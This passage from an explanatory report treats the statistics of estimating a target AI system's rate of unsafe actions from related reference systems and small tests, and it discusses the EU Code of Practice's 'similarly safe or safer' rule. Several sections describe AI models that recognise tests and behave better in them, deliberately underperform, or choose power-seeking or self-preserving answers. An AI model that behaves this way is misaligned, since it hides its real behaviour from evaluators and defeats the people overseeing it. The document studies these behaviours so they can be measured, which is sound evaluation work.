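One such alternative, again an inference for AI, is to add up the variance explained by each origin that two models share. Suppose the base model accounts for 40% of the variance in unsafe rates, the developer for 20% and the individual model for the rest. Two models then have a correlation of 0.6 if they share both base model and developer, 0.4 if they share only the base model and 0.2 if they share only the developer. If merging averages behaviour as it averages weights, a merged model shares half the base-model effect of each parent. An evaluator can estimate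 these percentages only if some developers use several base models and some base models are used by several developers.

Undisclosed ancestry causes errors in any of these methods. Suppose two of the five developers in the earlier example secretly built on the same base model, and their 12 models all correlate with one another at 0.6. The effective number then falls from 7.5 to 5.5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 make nearly identical mistakes, which suggests that undisclosed shared ancestry is a realistic possibility.

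Inferring a tree from the models' outputs, as PhyloLM does, could reveal such a link, but the tree may not fit the behaviour under study. Jäger's tree is built from words for 105 basic concepts and is used as a proxy for how similar languages' grammars and sounds should be. It reproduces 59 of the 84 recognised families that have at least four languages in the tree. Similar text could predict similar safety behaviour even less well, since how closely two models are related may depend on the trait being compared.

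Common web data is the hardest case, because it may relate every model to every other. If models from different developers have a correlation of 0.1, each of the 30 models has five close relatives and 24 distant ones, and the effective number falls to

30 / (1 + 5 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 4.7.

Even with an unlimited number of developers, the effective sample size could not exceed 10. Standard errors clustered by developer would not account for this limit. An influence that shifts every model equally cancels out of a slope, so it matters less when an evaluator compares models with more and less agentic training. It matters more for claims about how AI systems in general behave, and comparisons among models trained on the same web data can't show its size.

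## Can the bias be removed without testing the target?

Allowing for related systems corrects the margin of error, but not the bias from using pressure figures that the laboratory borrowed from R. Ciccone and Papaioannou propose an estimator that tries to remove this bias without measuring those figures on any other unit. Applied to AI systems, it would still need each system's rate of unsafe action in each situation. The correction also depends on which units are assumed to be related, and different assumptions can give quite different answers.

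### Estimating relatedness from outcomes

Outcomes contain some information about relatedness. Suppose carmakers in two countries both use unusually many customised inputs. If such inputs affect exports, both countries' car exports will probably be higher, or both lower, than predicted from the quality of their courts. If their exports differ from the predictions in the same direction in many industries, we can infer that the two countries probably use similar technology, even if neither publishes data on inputs.

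Ciccone and Papaioannou turn this idea into five steps:

1. Regress exports on court quality, with a constant for each country and industry and a separate slope for each industry. This uses no American input data. Then calculate how the residuals of each pair of countries covary across industries.
2. Assume that two countries' deviations are unrelated if their court quality differs by at least a threshold, τ (tau). Countries closer than that can be related in any way. The unrelated pairs show how much the regression itself has distorted the covariances.
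3. Remove this distortion from the other pairs. The way the residuals' variance changes with court quality gives the ratio α/β, and the covariances then give ρ for each pair.
4. Calculate A, B and δ.
5. Combine δ with the standard estimate, b, and solve for the true effect.

The second step needs some such assumption. The proofs in *Estimating Cross-Industry Cross-Country*, the appendix to the paper, show that without one, infinitely many patterns of relatedness would fit the same residuals. For example, if carmakers' technology becomes steadily more American as courts improve, the car industry's slope absorbs the effect on exports and the residuals don't show it. This is a problem because the same pattern biases the standard estimate.

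A threshold in x is a poor choice for AI systems. A developer can build two products on the same base model and give one a lot of agentic training and the other very little, which makes them far apart in x but closely related. It would be more sensible to assume that systems are unrelated if they share no developer, base model or teacher. Ciccone and Papaioannou allow for other structures of this kind, and note that simpler ones would leave fewer numbers to estimate.

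### Why there can be two solutions

The bias formula b = β(1 − s + sδ) can be rearranged as

(b − β)β = β²s(δ − 1).

Outcomes don't reveal s, because large deviations with a small effect leave the same residuals as small deviations with a large effect. Together with the variance of the reference's figures, however, they do reveal the product β²s, which Ciccone and Papaioannou call η (eta). The unknown effect, q, must therefore satisfy

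(b − q)q = η(δ − 1).

This is a quadratic equation whose two solutions add up to b. Each solution implies that s equals η/q². If this is 1 or more, the solution is impossible, because some of the variation must be common to all units. The table applies this to three AI cases with a true effect of 1 and an s of 0.4, so η is also 0.4. In the first case, no other system is related to R. The other two are the amplified and reversed cases from earlier.

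| Case | b | δ | True solution | Other solution | s implied by the other solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated systems | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Amplified | 1.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Reversed | −0.2 | −2 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.28 |

In the first case, the evaluator can reject −0.4 and recover the true effect. In the amplified case, both solutions are possible, but they are close together and well below the standard estimate of 1.8. In the reversed case, even an evaluator who knew δ and η exactly couldn't tell whether agentic training makes systems more or less sensitive to pressure.

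R's own slope is not enough to remove the bias, even though R's figures fit R exactly. In the model, each situation can also affect unsafe action in ways unrelated to pressure, and these effects can raise or lower every system's slope together.

Ciccone and Papaioannou prove that only one solution is possible when (δ − 1)²s is at most 1, which is always true if δ is between 0 and 2. Otherwise an evaluator can report both solutions or a range. If δ is above 2, the effect lies between b/δ and b(δ − 1)/δ, which is 0.6 to 1.2 in the amplified case. If δ is negative, the result only excludes a band of values around zero, which is −0.3 to 0.1 in the reversed case.

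### Nunn's estimate, corrected

Ciccone and Papaioannou applied the method to Nunn's data. They started with τ close to zero, so that no two countries could be related, and raised it until they could no longer identify the covariances from the data.

| Standard estimate | τ | Estimate of δ | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6, without controls | Below 0.02 | About 0 | About 7.2 |
| | 0.03–0.21 | 0.04 to 0.49 | 6.8 to 7.2 |
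| | 0.22–0.32 | Mostly negative | Up to 25% above 6.6 |
| | 0.33–0.40 | Very noisy | Bounds only |
| 6.4, with controls | Below 0.02 | About 0 | About 7 |
| | 0.03–0.11 | 0.09 to 1.3 | Above or below 6.4 |
| | 0.12–0.19 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 4.9 to 5.9 |
| | 0.20–0.23 | Mostly 0 to 1 | 6.5 to 6.7 |
| | 0.24–0.31 | Very noisy | Unclear |

Every clear estimate is positive, so Nunn's finding that good courts matter looks fairly reliable. The size of the effect is much less certain. With controls, raising τ from 0.19 to 0.20 moves the corrected effect from clearly below the standard estimate to slightly above it. Nothing about the countries changes between these two thresholds, and economic theory gives little reason to prefer either one.

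Ciccone and Papaioannou had tried a different correction in the 2016 version of their paper. Industries with more customised inputs may export more in some countries and less in others. Errors in the American figures pull both the positive and negative slopes towards zero, so they can only shrink the gap in average slope between the two groups of countries. Dividing this gap by the groups' difference in average court quality should therefore give a lower bound on the effect. For Nunn's data, the bound was 0.361 in standardised units, compared with a standard estimate of 0.289.

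This puts the true effect at least 25% above the standard estimate, whereas most of the later corrections without controls put it only 3–9% above, using the same data. A weakness in the earlier method may explain the difference. It calculates the slopes after subtracting each industry's average exports across countries, which makes the slopes average zero. Any data set will therefore give some positive and some negative slopes, even if the true slopes all have the same sign. For AI systems, the true slopes may well all have the same sign, since it is hard to think of many systems that would overstep less under pressure.

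### A second reference as an instrument

Another approach is to measure pressure on a second reference system, Q, and use that measurement as an instrument for R. According to *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020), a valid instrument correlates with the badly measured cause but not with the measurement error.

Suppose R's pressure has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 is common to all systems and 0.4 comes from R's deviations. T's rate of unsafe action rises by 1 point per unit of its own pressure. If T is unrelated to R, the covariance of R's pressure with T's rate is 0.6, and an ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.6/1 = 0.6. The instrumental estimate is instead

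covariance of Q's pressure with T's rate / covariance of Q's pressure with R's pressure.

If Q has the same variances as R but unrelated deviations, both covariances are 0.6 and the estimate is 1, the correct value. If R's and Q's deviations correlate at 0.5, as they may for two models from one developer, the denominator rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.75. The correction then removes less than half of the bias.

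The estimate can also be too large, if Q is related to T:

| ρ between Q and R | ρ between Q and T | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

So Q can be related to the other systems, as long as it is as closely related to T as it is to R. If Q is equally related to every system in the comparison, the instrument also removes the bias from driver estimation. In the amplified case, the slopes on Q's pressure were 1.8 and 1.2 when Q was unrelated to every system. Dividing both by 0.6 gives the true slopes, 3 and 2, and a β of 1. The same calculation gives a β of 1 in the reversed case and 0 in the spurious one.

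Testing R a second time is not a substitute. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) describes researchers who repeat an experiment and use the second set of results as instruments for the first, which works if the errors in the two rounds are independent. With R, only the chance errors are independent. If they account for 0.1 of the 0.4 error variance, the covariance between the two rounds is 0.9, and the estimated slope is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

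Averaging several similar references doesn't remove the bias either. In the 2019 version of their paper, Ciccone and Papaioannou conclude that the same analysis of the bias applies to studies that took industry data from several highly developed countries.

An evaluator can check whether Q's pressure correlates with R's, but often can't check whether their errors do. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* makes this point about instruments in general, whose validity usually depends on a convincing argument. *EnsembleIV* (2023) uses models trained for the same prediction task as instruments for one another, and it can allow for correlated errors. But it needs some cases where the true values are known, and getting those for T would mean testing T.

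A third reference, P, provides a partial check. If P and Q give very different estimates when each is used as the instrument, at least one of them is probably invalid. Agreement is less informative, because P and Q could both share R's errors.

### Holding out a whole developer

An evaluator can at least test how well a rule predicts scores for unfamiliar systems by holding out each developer's models in turn.

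*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, recommends choosing the check to match the intended use. Holding out a developer is suitable if T comes from a new developer. If T is R's successor, predicting each developer's newer models from its older ones makes more sense. The survey also warns that the held-out models must play no part in choosing questions, tuning or calibration. If a laboratory picked its 50 questions using every developer's models and left one developer out only when fitting the weights, the rule would look better than it is.

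*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* found only slightly larger errors for held-out families, but in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicts models' results from five selected tests, predictions for a held-out family were worse than in ordinary cross-validation on most data sets. The second paper acknowledges that it identified families from the models' names, so adapted models with uninformative names stayed in the fitting data. On one large collection of results, it therefore understated how much worse predictions are for an unfamiliar family.

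Relatedness can also affect the choice of test questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses grammar questions that had tricked models from five developers. This could have made the test unfairly hard for those developers' other models. To check for this, the paper selected, for each developer, the questions that had tricked at least two of the other four developers' models, and compared how much the developer's scores changed on this subset with how much everyone else's did. A laboratory that chose its situations because they were difficult for R could run a similar check.

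Testing the rule on a few developers doesn't provide much assurance, however. Suppose its error is below 3 points for each of five held-out developers. If a sixth is like a random draw from the same population, its error still has a one-in-six chance of being the largest of the six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 held-out developers.

In driver estimation, leaving out R's developer can remove the most harmful part of the bias. Economists sometimes drop the reference country, which Ciccone and Papaioannou say makes little difference when there are many other countries. Dropping all of R's relatives is a bigger change. If the remaining systems are all unrelated to R, only ordinary attenuation is left. The method fails if the remaining developers all use the same amount of training.

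### How wrong would R's figures have to be?

If the laboratory can't find a second reference, it can calculate which values of s and ρ would overturn its conclusion. Suppose it observes the slopes from the amplified case, 3 for R's developer and 1.2 for the others, but doesn't know how well R's figures fit the other developers' systems. Assuming that they fit R's own family exactly, and that the two groups differ by one unit of training, the corrected effect is

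β = 3 − 1.2 / (1 − s + sρ),

where ρ is the other developers' relatedness to R.

| s | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | −3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The standard estimate, 1.8, is too high in every cell. Training makes systems more sensitive to pressure in nine of the 12 cells, but that count means little because the laboratory chose the ranges. The point where the conclusion changes is more useful. The effect is zero when 1 − s + sρ, the correlation between R's pressure and the other systems', equals 0.4. The laboratory therefore needs only a good reason to believe that this correlation is above 0.4, and doesn't need to know s and ρ separately.

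DiTraglia and García-Jimeno (2016), in *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models*, observe that researchers often discuss measurement error but lack formal tools for including their beliefs about it in their estimates. They also argue that beliefs about an instrument's validity can't be considered in isolation. The same applies to beliefs about s and ρ. An evaluator who thinks that R is highly unusual and unrelated to other developers' systems must also accept that its figures correlate poorly with theirs. Stating the plausible range before calculating the effect would make it harder to choose a range that protects the preferred conclusion.

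### Few developers and secret training data

Ciccone and Papaioannou's full estimator is poorly suited to AI systems at present. Even with Nunn's 222 industries, its results became very noisy when many countries could be related, and a safety evaluation would probably have far fewer kinds of situation. The estimator also treats all the remaining variation in outcomes as deviations in the industry characteristic. But measured rates of unsafe action also have random error, typically about 3 points over 100 runs for a true rate of 10% and only 1.4 points for a true rate of 2%. If systems with more agentic training overstep more often for some unrelated reason, this error will make their residuals vary more, which could appear in the third step as an effect of training on sensitivity to pressure.

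An instrument needs far less data, but the laboratory has to know enough about Q's origins to argue that Q is equally related to all the systems. That is difficult because developers rarely publish their training data and some models are probably related in ways that haven't been disclosed. Data that all developers use to the same extent would not be a problem, because Q would be as close to T as to R. Undisclosed training on one competitor's outputs would be more damaging, since it could make Q unusually close to some of the systems.

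The sensitivity table is probably the most useful of these methods for now, because the laboratory can use it without knowing who trained on what. It may also show that the conclusion is fragile. In that case, the most valuable new evidence would be pressure measurements on a few systems from other developers.

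## How much does a small test of the target improve the estimate?

Measuring pressure on other developers' systems helps find what causes a behaviour. If the laboratory only wants to know how often T takes unauthorised actions, it can do better by testing T itself in a few situations. Even a small random sample of T's results can remove the bias of an estimate based on R. R's results can also make the estimate from that sample more precise, though usually not by much when the behaviour is rare.

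### Correcting R's average

Suppose the laboratory knows R's rate in every situation of interest and tests T in a random sample of them. It can then estimate T's average rate as

R's average over all situations + average of (T's rate − R's rate) over the tested situations.

R's average alone, used as an estimate of T's average, is off by the average difference between the two systems. The second term estimates that difference, so across repeated random samples R's figures cancel out and the mean of the estimates is T's average.

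In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) use this formula to combine a few accurate measurements with many machine predictions. They note that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator, and they relate it to augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which they credit to Robins and Rotnitzky's 1995 work on missing data. AIPW is the method that still beat the plain average for stronger targets in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

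In this invented example, the laboratory can test T in only one of four situations. W is a badly chosen reference that oversteps most where T oversteps least. The last two columns of each row give the estimates of T's average that the laboratory would get by testing T in that situation. All figures are percentages.

| Situation | R's rate | W's rate | T's rate | Estimate using R | Estimate using W |
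|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A bad reference makes the corrected estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Both references average 6%, four points too low, but the corrected estimates average 10%, the true value. The typical error is 2.9 points with R and 6.7 with W, compared with 4.5 if the laboratory ignores both references and uses T's single result.

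This works only if the laboratory chooses the situation at random. If it always tests A or B, perhaps because they are easy to set up, the estimates average 8.5% with R and 3.5% with W, and repeating those tests would not help.

The laboratory can test some situations more often than others if it knows the chance of choosing each one and divides each difference by that chance. A situation with a 10% chance then counts four times as much as one with a 40% chance. This is the "inverse propensity weighting" in AIPW's name, where "propensity" means the chance of being tested, not a system's tendency to behave in some way.

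The predictions must also be independent of T's test results. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn against "double-dipping", or using the same data to fit the predictions and to correct them. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are and the confidence interval too narrow. One solution is to split the sample into parts and predict the results in each part from the others.

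### How many tests is a reference worth?

The laboratory doesn't have to give R's figures full weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, w, which for an average gives

T's sample average + w × (R's overall average − R's average in the sample).

If the sample happens to contain situations in which R oversteps unusually often, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate. Setting w = 1 gives the original formula, and setting w = 0 leaves R out of the estimate.

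Let V_T and V_R be the variances of the two systems' rates across situations, and C their covariance. If the laboratory knows R's overall average exactly, the variance of the estimate from n tests is

(V_T − 2wC + w²V_R) / n.

The variance is smallest when w is C/V_R, the slope of a regression of T's rates on R's. The minimum is V_T(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between the two systems' rates. Without R the variance would be V_T/n, so n tests of T with R are worth n/(1 − r²) tests without it. The table shows what 100 tests are worth if R's rates vary as much as T's.

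| Correlation between T and R | Full weight on R | Best weight on R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

If the earlier correlations of 0.6 for an unrelated system and 0.9 for a close relative also held for rates of unauthorised action, the relative would be a far more useful reference. Its closeness to T also can't create a false effect here, because the laboratory is estimating one system's average, not comparing systems.

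The best weight is hard to find with very small samples because the laboratory has to estimate it from the same few tests. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, a tuned weight helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. The threshold is about 0.33 for 11 tests and 0.14 for 50.

The figures in the table also hold only if the laboratory measures T's rate accurately in each tested situation, which takes many runs. If it runs T once per situation, each result is 0 or 1 and mostly reflects chance. Suppose T oversteps in 10% of runs on average, and its rate varies between situations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of single results is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and differences between situations account for 0.01 of it. Even if R's rates followed T's perfectly, r² would be 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11,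 and 100 runs combined with R's results would give an estimate as precise as about 113 runs without them.

### Correcting a judge model with human labels

A judge model can be more useful than a reference system because it scores the same run that a human scores, including its chance events. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction to judges by averaging the judge's verdicts on many outputs, then subtracting the judge's average error on a smaller set that humans have also labelled.

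The paper's variance formula shows how accurate the judge has to be. Suppose T oversteps in 10% of runs, the judge scores 10,000 runs, and people label another 500 that the judge also scores. The labels alone would give a typical error of 1.34 points. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs would flag 18% of all runs. The correction removes this bias, but if the judge's scores get full weight, the typical error rises to 1.42 points, which is worse than using the labels alone. With the best weight, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 800 labels without the judge.

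If the judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs, the typical error falls to 0.68 points even at full weight, and the 500 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,900 labels would without the judge. False alarms matter this much because harmless runs outnumber violations nine to one.

A judge model saves few human labels when it often disagrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's preferences matched human ones in 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. If each answer wins about half its comparisons, the correlation is about 0.37, and adding GPT-5.2's judgments to 1,000 human labels would give only about the precision of 1,155 human labels alone, however many comparisons GPT-5.2 judged. The paper's method therefore uses a classifier, trained to predict where the judge and people will agree, to filter the judge's labels.

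People may also label a smaller unit than the one being scored. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search engines, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. It tests the method on a public test set and in a live experiment with users. Evaluators of AI agents would face the same mismatch if people labelled single steps but the laboratory wanted a rate per run.

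The correction treats human labels as the truth, so it can't reveal violations that people also miss. The labels must also come from T's own runs. Judges tend to overrate models related to them, so a judge's average error on R's outputs may differ considerably from its average error on T's.

### Rare harmful acts

If T takes no harmful action in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of taking none in 300 runs. Lowering this 95% upper confidence limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful action.

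R's results help only if R fails in the same situations as T. Suppose each system fails in 100 of 10,000 situations and behaves the same way each time a given situation is repeated.

| Failures in common | Correlation | What 300 tests of T are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 1,564 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 397 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 302 |

Two systems can therefore have the same failure rate and still tell an evaluator almost nothing about each other.

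These values describe the average over many samples, but a single sample can be misleading. If R fails in only 0.1% of situations, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of R's failures. If T doesn't fail in the sample either, every difference is zero. The formula then returns R's rate, and the correction appears to have no error.

The laboratory could instead test T in all 100 situations where R failed, plus 200 random others. Suppose T fails in 40 of the 100 and none of the 200. The best estimate is 40 failures in 10,000 situations, or 0.4%. But T could still fail in up to about 1.5% of the other situations, so the upper limit on its overall rate is about 1.9%, which is higher than the limit from 300 random tests without a failure. Knowing where R failed helps the laboratory find T's failures, but it is not evidence that T doesn't fail elsewhere.

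### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

An evaluator can get more from a small test by measuring how close T came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. It then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries, using a pattern that extreme-value theory predicts for many distributions. Under this pattern, −log p, where p is the riskiest query's elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

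For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The natural logarithms, without their minus signs, are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. The method then predicts 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

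They also forecast how likely some system prompt was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. These questions are also much simpler than long tasks with tools, where estimating the probabilities by repeated runs would take a lot of compute.

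Another method makes the behaviour more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more likely and samples from the altered model. It then weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular harmful output once in 100 attempts and the original gives it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000.

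The altered version has much the same role as a reference system. It doesn't bias the estimate as long as it can produce every harmful output that the original can, but it can make the estimate very imprecise. If it almost never produces the original's most common kind of harmful output, most estimates will be too low and a few far too high.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collected a billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to see what its rare outputs look like. The 21 tasks covered behaviours such as swearing or switching language, with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. Methods that changed only the prompt or the model's internal activity took little compute, but stopped improving much after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour kept improving, but took about a million runs to catch up. No method matched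 the real outputs faithfully with little compute, even for behaviours that a simple text search can detect.

### If T recognises the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if T recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose T oversteps in 5% of the runs it treats as real and 0.5% of the runs it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. In real use, its rate would be 5% if it never mistook real work for a test.

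More tests would only narrow the interval around 1.4%. Correcting the estimate with T's test results could even make it worse. If R recognises tests less often than T does and has a measured rate of 4%, the correction moves the estimate from 4% to 1.4%, away from the true figure. A random sample of T's real work during a limited release would avoid this problem, but it can't be collected until T is in use.

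### Borrowing from another population

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they use results from adults to judge a treatment for children. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reports 218 methods for this, 184 of them Bayesian. Most of the Bayesian methods give outside data less weight the more those data conflict with data from the target. It is again an inference that these methods apply to R and T.

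The simplest method is the power prior, which counts each outside observation as a fraction of an observation. Suppose R overstepped in 60 of 1,000 runs and T in 10 of 100. If each of R's runs counts as a tenth of a run, the combined rate is (6 + 10)/(100 + 100), or 8%. Unlike AIPW, this method pulls the estimate towards R's rate even if the laboratory chose its tests at random. But the laboratory needs only each system's totals, not results from both in the same situations.

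If each run on R counted as a fixed fraction of a run on T, enough runs on R would outweigh T's results. A hierarchical model avoids this by assuming that systems' true rates vary around a common average. If the standard deviation of those rates is 2 points, R's 1,000 runs count as about 66 under the review's formula, and unlimited runs would count as only about 70. But one reference system can't show how much systems vary, so the laboratory would need to assume a figure or get results from several systems.

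With a mixture prior, the weight given to R's results depends on T's results. Suppose R took no harmful action in 10,000 runs. The laboratory gives 50% weight to the view that R's record applies to T, and 50% to the view that T's rate of harmful action is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It then runs T 100 times. If T takes no harmful actions, the weight on R's record rises to 99%. The weight stays at about 50% if T takes one harmful action, and falls to about 1% if it takes two.

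This method protects the laboratory against a reference that is visibly wrong, but it helps little when harmful actions are too rare for a small test to show a conflict. If T acts harmfully in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no harmful action. The laboratory would then put almost all the weight on R's clean record and conclude that T is far safer than it is. The method also can't detect a fault that affects both systems' tests. If R and T both recognise tests and behave well in them, their results will agree and the laboratory will give R's record more weight.

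Wang and colleagues suggest that borrowing the difference between treated and untreated patients may be safer than borrowing the outcomes themselves. For AI systems, this could mean directly measuring T's rate of unauthorised actions without a safeguard, and using R to estimate how much the safeguard would reduce that rate.

Ignoring outside data also has a drawback. Mielke, Akacha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assumptions, Modeling and Risks* that it can leave an interval so wide that people conclude no decision is possible, which is itself a decision. This argument is strongest when more data on the target are hard to get, as is often the case in studies of children with a rare disease. It is weaker for an AI system, because a laboratory with access to T can usually run it another thousand times.

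## When may a reference system's results replace a new safety test?

A laboratory that can easily run T another thousand times may still want to use R's results in place of slower work, such as giving an outside team several weeks with T. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule for this. A developer whose new model qualifies can do without outside evaluators but must still run its own tests.

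### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms they could cause. Signing the Code of Practice for these models is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way to show compliance and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

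Every signatory must assess at least four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories compare T with R separately for each risk, so T may be similar to R for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

R can be a "safe reference model" for a risk under these conditions:

1. R was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its provider has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
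2. The provider has enough visibility into R's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and other relevant characteristics. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models. It also presumes it for any other model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that R's risks are unacceptable.

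T is then "similarly safe or safer" under three further conditions:

1. After identifying T's risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. T scores no higher than R on any relevant quick test set, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in characteristics, including propensities, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

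The provider also has to leave a safety margin for missing information and measurement error. The table shows what it gains.

| Duty | If T qualifies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by outside experts before release | Lifted for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Lifted for that risk |
| Six-monthly report updates for the provider's most capable models | Lifted if T qualifies for every identified risk |
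| Public summary of the report on T | Lifted |
| The provider's own evaluations | Remain |
| Report on T to the AI Office | Remains, and must justify every condition above |
| Monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents | Remain |

If R later loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another one or carry out the duties it skipped.

As Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But she points out that providers still partly decide what counts as safe. The Commission has since published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should manage the risks, but apparently nothing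 on how to apply the similarity conditions.

A related argument is that a risky model adds little danger if competitors already sell comparable ones. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use this "marginal risk" argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The similarity rule is stricter about the comparison, because it requires the reference system's own risks to be acceptable.

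### What each similarity shows

Equal scores on capability tests are evidence that T can't do much more than R, and the evidence is stronger when the tests have more questions. Suppose R and T both score 40% on 200 questions. If their answers are unrelated, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 9.6 percentage points, so T could be considerably better than R. If R and T tend to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 6.8 points. Even with that correlation, reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,300 questions, which is a lot for a quick test.

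The requirement that no score be higher also makes it hard for T to pass even if it is exactly as capable as R. Each test is about as likely to favour one as the other, so T would score no higher on all of ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 attempts. Allowing T to exceed R by up to two standard errors on each test raises its chance of passing all ten to 79%. But on the 200-question test, even with related answers, two standard errors is about seven points, which is not negligible.

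The rule therefore works best for models that are clearly weaker than the reference, such as smaller and cheaper versions of a flagship. A new flagship usually scores higher than the old one, so the old one's results will seldom be able to replace a new test for risks that grow with general capability.

A low score can also mean that the test failed to bring out what T can do, or that T deliberately underperformed. Samwald and colleagues require evaluation techniques that minimise both problems. Even an accurate capability score is weak evidence of propensity. The two 70B Llama models in Wang and colleagues' comparison did about equally well on science questions but very differently on harmful tasks.

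Those two models also share a developer. When a provider compares its own models, the main advantage is that it can look up how it trained each one. That access is a good reason for the Code to presume visibility, but it isn't evidence that the models behave alike.

If two models share an architecture, the same test software will probably work on both, and the laboratory can expect them to accept similar kinds of input. But their behaviour depends largely on their weights, which further training changes. Starting from the same weights makes a model more likely to inherit some of the other's traits, but in the experiments on subliminal learning, even the direction of the change could be hard to predict.

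The condition about known differences comes closest to addressing propensities, but its value depends on how thoroughly the provider has looked for them. Suppose one successor in ten is materially more likely than its predecessor to overstep. If the provider hasn't checked, the chance that T is such a model remains 10%. If the provider ran a test that detects half of these models and found nothing, the chance falls to 5.3%. With a test that detects 90% of them, it falls to 1.1%. In all three cases, the provider could truthfully report that it knows of no difference. The duty to run internal evaluations should prevent providers from skipping the check entirely, but the Code leaves them considerable freedom over which propensities to test and how.

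### Arguments by analogy in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Comparative arguments are one of its main types of argument, and analogy is one of the kinds of reasoning that a case can use.

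For T, an argument by analogy would go roughly like this:

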